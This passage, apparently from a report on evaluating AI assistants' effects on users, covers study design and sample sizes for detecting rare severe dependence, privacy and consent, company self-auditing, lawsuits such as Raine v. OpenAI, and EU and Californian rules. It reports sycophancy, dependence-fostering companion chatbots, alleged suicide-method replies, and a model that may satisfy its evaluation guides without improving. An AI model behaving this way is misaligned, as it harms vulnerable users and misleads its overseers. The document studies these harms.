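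The study's main weakness for detecting interaction harm is that it examined each conversation separately, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to privacy restrictions. If the woman in the invented example asked in 30 separate chats whether she was right to avoid her friends, each chat could be rated mild and the results would not show the pattern. OpenAI's study shows that a company can follow people over time while keeping only labels, so Anthropic could in principle link each user's severity ratings in the same way.

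### A survey linked to records of use

Anthropic's newest study followed individuals by surveying 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveying 624 of them again in September, and matching their answers with usage data (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

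*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives more figures. Time spent, active days and number of conversations had no clear association with wellbeing. People who said they used AI deliberately and could control their use scored higher on all four wellbeing measures, most clearly on self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36). Over the six months, only people's sense of their own capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27.

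These results are a reason not to measure harm by hours of use, but they don't show that deliberate use protects people. Someone who feels in control of life in general may give favourable answers to both sets of questions. Only 28% of participants answered the second survey, and there was no comparison group that didn't use Claude, so the fall in capability could have other causes. Records from one company also exclude people's use of other assistants.

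### Why an average can miss severe harm

Suppose that a new feature raises the share of users with severe dependence from 0.15% to 0.20%. In a product with 800 million weekly users, that would be 400,000 more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, a randomised trial needs:

*people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the feature. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Filling in the rates gives:

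*7.84 × (0.001498 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 110,000*

The trial would need about 220,000 people in total. OpenAI and MIT paid participants $100 each to complete their four-week trial, and 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited completed it. At that price and completion rate, a university would have to recruit about 570,000 people and pay participants $22 million. A trial with 500 people per arm would have, on average, about one severe case in each arm. It could reliably detect the harm only if the feature raised the rate to roughly 2%, a 13-fold increase.

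Comparing average scores would be even less sensitive. If each additional severe case also became two standard deviations lonelier, and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by 0.001 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 16 million people per arm. Evaluators worried about severe harm should therefore count severe cases as well as compare averages.

The calculation assumes that the trial identifies every case correctly. With the classifier from the earlier example, which finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users, the required sample rises to about 235,000 users per arm.

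Outsiders can run a cheaper study by recruiting people who are already at high risk. If 5% of very heavy users have severe dependence and the feature raises this by the same proportion, to 6.7%, about 3,100 people per arm would be enough. The researchers would have to select these users before the feature reached them. Otherwise, the feature might have made some of them heavy users, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The result would not cover light users whom the feature might turn into heavy ones.

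### What companies can randomise

A company can easily get these numbers. It could also survey a random sample of each group in its A/B tests about loneliness, dependence and regret. But these tests, like Meta's seven-day ones, are often too short for dependence to develop.

A holdback group, which doesn't get the feature, continues the comparison after launch. If millions of other users have the feature, their rate of severe dependence is known precisely, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the holdback group. In the invented example, a holdback group of about 47,000 people would then be enough, or roughly one in 17,000 of a product's 800 million users.

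Measuring the outcome is harder than finding enough users. If only 5% of users answer a questionnaire, the holdback group needs 940,000 people to yield 47,000 answers. The feature may also affect who answers, for instance by making dependent users more willing to respond to anything in the app. Classifying everyone's conversations avoids both problems, but the feature could distort the labels. An assistant with memory may mention a shared history more often, and a classifier could label this as attachment even if the user feels no closer to the assistant. The company could check for this by surveying a few thousand people from each group and seeing whether the labels match their answers equally well in both.

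People also stop using the product over the months. Comparing only those who remain will make a feature look more harmful than it is if it keeps unhappy users who would otherwise have quit, and safer than it is if it drives them away. The company should therefore try to survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who have deleted the app. As in a trial of memory, some holdback groups should consist of new users.

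### What repeated measures add

Mitchell and colleagues give an example of why dates matter. Someone who refers to depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while ten references spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a worsening problem. A count of flagged messages would be the same in both cases. OpenAI describes recognising "risk that only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term challenge, and its current work on this concentrates on self-harm and harm to others.

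Repeated measures can also show whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. A feature that makes people slightly more dependent in the first month, with no further increase by the sixth, calls for a different response from one whose effect doubles every month. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for turning points, when someone's behaviour begins to change faster. They also note that people's goals and circumstances change over months, so a turning point in one person's chats may be caused by a divorce rather than the product. Comparing randomly assigned groups solves this problem for estimates of the average effect.

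Asking people the same questions at the start and end of a trial also reduces the number of participants it needs. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, researchers need about half as many people. The reduction is usually much smaller when the trial counts rare new cases of severe dependence, because almost everyone gives the same answer at the start.

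### Privacy and consent

An audit of dependence involves some of the most private things people type. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic used for its disempowerment study. Models summarise and group conversations, and staff see the patterns without reading the chats. This protects users but makes mistakes harder to notice. Sharma and colleagues found during development that the summaries didn't always match the conversations.

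Outside researchers can usually read the text, with the donor's permission. *From Reliance to Overreliance* ran its models on the researchers' own computers, so that no outside company received the chats, and lightly paraphrased the excerpts it published. Neither step obtains consent from the other people mentioned in a conversation. If the woman in the invented example donated her history, researchers would also receive what she wrote about her flatmate and her colleague.

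Phang and colleagues believe that users should be informed about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join, particularly if researchers are looking for harm. This is a strong argument against giving people a version that the company suspects is dangerous, but a weaker one against delaying a new feature for some users, who keep the product they had. It is also odd to require special consent for testing whether a feature makes people lonely, but not for testing whether it increases use.

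One compromise is to ask for consent before assigning people to versions. Those who agree will differ from other users, so the result may not apply to everyone. But the comparison between versions will still be fair, because everyone assigned to either version will have agreed.

### Who checks the company

Company studies are open to bias because companies assess their own products. They choose the definitions, run the classifiers and decide what to publish. OpenAI uses its guides to sensitive conversations both to train its models and to evaluate them, so a model could learn to satisfy the guides without becoming better for users. Some findings become public only by accident. In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared. The document put the share of conversations in which users wanted life advice at about 15%, and company researchers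 warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions, according to Faisal (2026) in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*.

Companies have also published unfavorable results, including Anthropic's finding that users tend to approve of potentially disempowering conversations. Both companies have released the prompts behind their classifiers. An outside team could run these prompts on donated chats, have clinicians label the same chats independently, and report how often the classifiers and clinicians agree. This would test the classifiers, but not whether the company applied them to a fair sample. To check the sampling, an independent auditor would need to choose the sample and run the analysis on the company's own systems.

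Disclosure by companies would help even without such access. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists questions to ask companies. The same questions could be asked about other design choices.

| Question for the company | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Has it A/B tested more and less sycophantic behaviour, and what happened to growth, retention and paid subscriptions? | Whether it knew that flattery was profitable |
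| Has it compared single sessions with longer use that includes memory? | Whether memory makes replies less critical |
| Does longer memory increase use or subscriptions? | Whether it has a commercial reason to keep a risky setting |
| What internal reports and user complaints did it receive, and what did it do about them? | Whether it ignored warnings |
| Who approves updates, and does executives' pay depend on growth or daily messages? | Whether the people responsible gain from heavier use |
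| Which independent parties can test the system before release? | Whether anyone else could find the problem in time |

A company could answer these questions without revealing how much harm its tests could have missed. It should also disclose how many people were in each group, how long it followed them, how many answered, every outcome it measured, and the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. Otherwise it could truthfully report that it found no increase in severe dependence, even if its test was too small to detect one reliably. In the invented example, a test with 5,000 users per group would find, on average, about ten cases with the feature and seven or eight without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

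## What courts and regulators ask to be shown

A company can decline to answer an outside researcher's questions about its A/B tests, but it has much less choice when a court orders it to hand over documents or a regulator demands data. The facts that courts and regulators need to establish therefore influence which evidence people collect and who sees it.

### Claims about design and claims about content

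A content claim holds a company responsible for a particular message, such as a video that encouraged self-harm. Section 230, a 1996 US law, usually blocks such claims when a platform's user posted the message. A design claim concerns how the company built the product, such as whether videos play one after another without a pause.

The details vary between US states, but people who sue over design mostly rely on the following claims.

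| Claim | What they must show about the company's conduct | What they must show about its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was more dangerous than users would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Often nothing |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | A careful company would have foreseen the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk | It knew of the risk or should have known |
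| Deception | It misled consumers about the product | Depends on the state's law |

For the first three, they must also show that the defect, carelessness or missing warning caused their injury. A court weighing risks against benefits will often consider whether the company could have used a safer design. A feature ablation makes that comparison, but courts seldom have one.

### The Los Angeles verdict

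The first of these social media addiction cases to reach a jury ended on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it was weighing its legal options. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

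The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties and whether defective design had caused the harm. They did not have to find that the apps were the only cause of her depression and anxiety. She testified that she had withdrawn from friends and family and used to run to the school bathroom to check her likes. The companies pointed to medical records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. They also argued that scientists had not shown that social media causes mental illness.

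Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted and what it knew about its young users, but much weaker evidence of causation. A high return rate doesn't show that the children who returned became depressed, or which feature brought them back.

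The verdict doesn't show what would have happened to Kaley without autoplay. Her lawyers presented several features together, and the jury judged their effect on one person. The social media experiments described earlier did not isolate autoplay or infinite scroll either.

Using internal research as evidence that a company knew about a harm can also discourage companies from doing such research. A company that studies whether its product makes people dependent may create documents that its opponents later show to a jury, while a company that measures only session length has fewer such documents. A legal duty to test for harm would reduce this incentive.

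### What settlements leave undecided

Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 others, few of which have reached a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, which left only Snap to face the jury.

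The largest agreement came in August. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling the claims of 47 states. Claims Journal values Meta's settlements with states and territories at up to $18 billion and says Meta agreed to change how both apps work for teenagers.

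A settlement does not prove that a product caused harm. Meta may have paid because it expected to lose, or to avoid even a small chance of a far larger penalty. The changes to the apps could still produce evidence if Meta introduced them for randomly chosen groups of teenagers at different times and measured sleep and mood in each group. If Meta makes all the changes for everyone at once, researchers will have only a before-and-after comparison.

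Some of the biggest penalties against Meta have been for deception, which did not require proof that design made anyone ill. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms for young users. In October, a judge in the state imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. To prove deception, a state can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which is usually easier than proving that a notification caused a teenager's depression.

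### From an average effect to one person's injury

Even a perfect randomised trial would not settle most individual lawsuits. A trial estimates how many additional people a feature harms, whereas a court has to decide whether it harmed the person who is suing, normally on the standard of "more likely than not". If *r*₀ is the rate of harm without the feature and *r*₁ the rate with it, then:

*share of cases caused by the feature = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁*

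In the invented example from the previous section, a feature raised the rate of severe dependence from 0.15% to 0.20%. If we know only that someone used the product and became severely dependent, the chance that the feature was responsible is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. That chance passes 50% only when the feature more than doubles the rate, here to above 0.30%. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a benchmark in cases about drugs and chemicals.

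The formula assumes that the feature never prevents a case. If it causes some cases and prevents others, it is responsible for a larger share than the formula gives. Evidence about the individual can also change the probability considerably. Logs might show that someone's use rose sharply the week the feature arrived, or that it had already been rising for months.

Each of the 400,000 additional people harmed in that example might still lose in court if the trial's results were their only evidence, but a regulator can act on the total without identifying any of them. Evaluators who want their results to be useful to both courts and regulators should therefore report the rates in each group as well as the average effect.

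### Whether design claims are speech claims in disguise

Critics of design claims argue that any harm comes from the content, since an endless feed of blank pages would hold nobody's attention. Selecting and ordering posts is also a form of expression, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices in compiling other people's posts. If juries can punish companies for making feeds too compelling, companies may remove lawful material that some users value.

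The usual reply is that a company can often fix a design without changing any message. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. The parents said the filter encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously, a claim that did not depend on what anyone had written. A company could likewise stop notifications at night or add a pause between videos, whatever they contain.

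Evaluators could test how far autoplay's effect depends on content by switching it on and off for several kinds of video. If it prolonged viewing by about as much for cookery as for beauty advice, this would support treating autoplay as a cause in its own right. If it mattered only for beauty advice, critics who blame the content would have a stronger case, though not a conclusive one. A design can be at fault even if it does harm only in combination with something else, as faulty brakes do harm only when somebody drives the car.

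This argument is much less convincing for an AI assistant's reply style, because a company can't make a companion chatbot less affectionate without changing its words, whereas it can delay a notification without rewriting it. Memory is an intermediate case. Switching it off changes what the assistant writes, but banning it does not favour one opinion over another. Courts may therefore treat features of the same chatbot differently.

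### Chatbots in court

Section 230 is a less obvious defence for a chatbot company, because its own model writes the replies. Such companies can still invoke the First Amendment, as the maker of Character.AI did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters.

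In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Garcia could bring product liability claims over alleged defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in it. Because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered the evidence.

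Other complaints combine claims about features with claims about particular messages. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like manner and sycophancy fostered dependence. They also allege that it gave their son information about suicide methods in specific replies, which an output-level evaluation should catch. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a jury found for the parents because of those replies alone, the verdict would provide no evidence about whether memory contributed to the harm. A judge could make the verdict more informative by asking the jury for a separate finding on each alleged defect.

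Kentucky brought a consumer-protection case against Character.AI in January 2026, and other states have sued OpenAI. Their complaints are allegations, so evaluators should not cite them as findings. As in New Mexico, a state may be able to win by proving that a company misrepresented its product's safety, but such a win would not establish how often the product did harm.

Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale make it less likely that a court will test the claims against it. In the US, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, though states can usually continue enforcing consumer law. A buyer can often acquire the assets without the old liabilities. Those assets can include chat histories and experiment records that researchers would need to study the app's effects on its users. A bankruptcy court can put conditions on a sale of personal data, but it has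 no general duty to preserve such records for research.

### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

European regulators can act without identifying an injured person. The Digital Services Act, an EU law in force since 2022, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' wellbeing. In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the act. The case concerns the platform's design and rests on the duty to assess such risks (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

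The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system as features of that design. According to the Commission, TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It drew on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction.

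Indicators such as use after midnight are better than total hours, because a child using an app at 2am is probably losing sleep. They still can't show what caused the use, since an already anxious child may be awake anyway. A company could solve this by measuring them in its A/B tests. If minors used the app less after midnight in a version without autoplay, the company would know that autoplay contributed to their late-night use.

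The Commission suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok can contest the findings. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) still described them as preliminary in early November, and no final decision had been reported by then.

### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply to any business that targets EU consumers. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on addictive design. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let adults switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so.

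The proposal does apply to chatbots. Article 17 covers certain AI interactions, along with autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Eastmoney's report on a leaked draft says these interactions involve AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage continued use. The draft also covered notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, so it could cover an "I missed you" message from a companion chatbot, but probably not a reminder the user had set.

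EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that breaching one of the new digital obligations would automatically count as unfair. A regulator would have to show that the law covers the feature, but not that a missing off switch harmed anyone. A company's internal plans could show what it designed a feature to do, and its A/B tests could show what it should have foreseen. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

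Two definitions would affect what evaluators measure. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", a choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. Evidence that a closing hook keeps people in a conversation could therefore matter even if they never buy anything. Circumstances, as well as age or disability, could make a person vulnerable, but only if the circumstances are grave enough to impair the person's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not.

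Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features.

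ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also argues that a gripping novel might be addictive under the Commission's definition. ITIF is right that the evidence on individual features is limited, but researchers can measure overuse even if it isn't a disorder. In the smartphone experiment described earlier, people chose to limit their own future use, which few readers do with novels.

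An off switch alone will not produce good evidence about a feature, because users choose whether to turn it off. A company could instead randomly assign new users to start with the feature on or off and let everyone change it. Comparing the groups as assigned would show the effect of the default setting, which the Commission had to choose.

### Dependence and memory in the proposed KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission proposed stricter rules for minors in the KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both.

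Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). They would also have to assess risks before launch, and all but small companies would have to monitor them afterwards. A social network could not activate such a chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

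This proposal comes closer than any other rule discussed here to regulating interaction harm. Roeingh's example is an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. The proposal doesn't ban companionship or emotional engagement, so a provider has to predict when attachment will turn into dependence, which may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can make a model warm and agreeable without any instruction to act as a friend.

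The article would also stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it, for example if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. Evidence for the default restriction is mixed. Stored notes make models more sycophantic in tests, but in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on adults' wellbeing. In the same trial, relationship-seeking replies increased attachment, so the rule on simulated relationships has more support. Neither result is strong evidence about children. A provider could also meet the duty to assess risks by testing only with simulated users, unless regulators specify what counts as adequate evidence.

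### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots more narrowly. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use to take a break. The woman in the invented example would get no such reminder, because she is an adult and talks for only two hours a night. People injured by a violation can sue.

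From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This count will be hard to interpret without the number of users and the detector's error rates, and even with them, readers could learn little from it about dependence. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

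In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm from companion chatbots, before and after launch. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they approve characters. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. The answers could reveal whether companies have ever tested a feature's effect on dependence, which outsiders can rarely find out.

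### Who gets to see the data

| Route | What the company provides | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US lawsuit | Internal documents and data relevant to the claims | The parties and the court; the public sees mainly what comes out at trial |
| Digital Services Act investigation | Internal data and answers to questions | The Commission |
| Digital Services Act risk reports | Yearly assessments of systemic risks | Anyone, after the company removes confidential parts |
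| Digital Services Act researcher access | Data for an approved project | Vetted researchers |
| SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
| FTC inquiry | Answers about testing, monitoring and revenue | The FTC, which can publish findings but must protect trade secrets |

Settlements reduce what the public learns from lawsuits, because documents that never appear at trial often stay confidential. Researchers therefore have the most to gain from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which since October 2025 has let them apply to a national regulator for a very large platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study systemic risks in the EU. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security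 risk. The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data researchers might request.

This access has large gaps for AI assistants. It applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app with two million users would fall outside it, even if they talked to it for hours every night. Researchers also can't use Article 40 to make a company run a new experiment. If a company randomised its closing questions for a week and recorded only how long people stayed, researchers could obtain those records but couldn't tell from them whether people were glad to have stayed.
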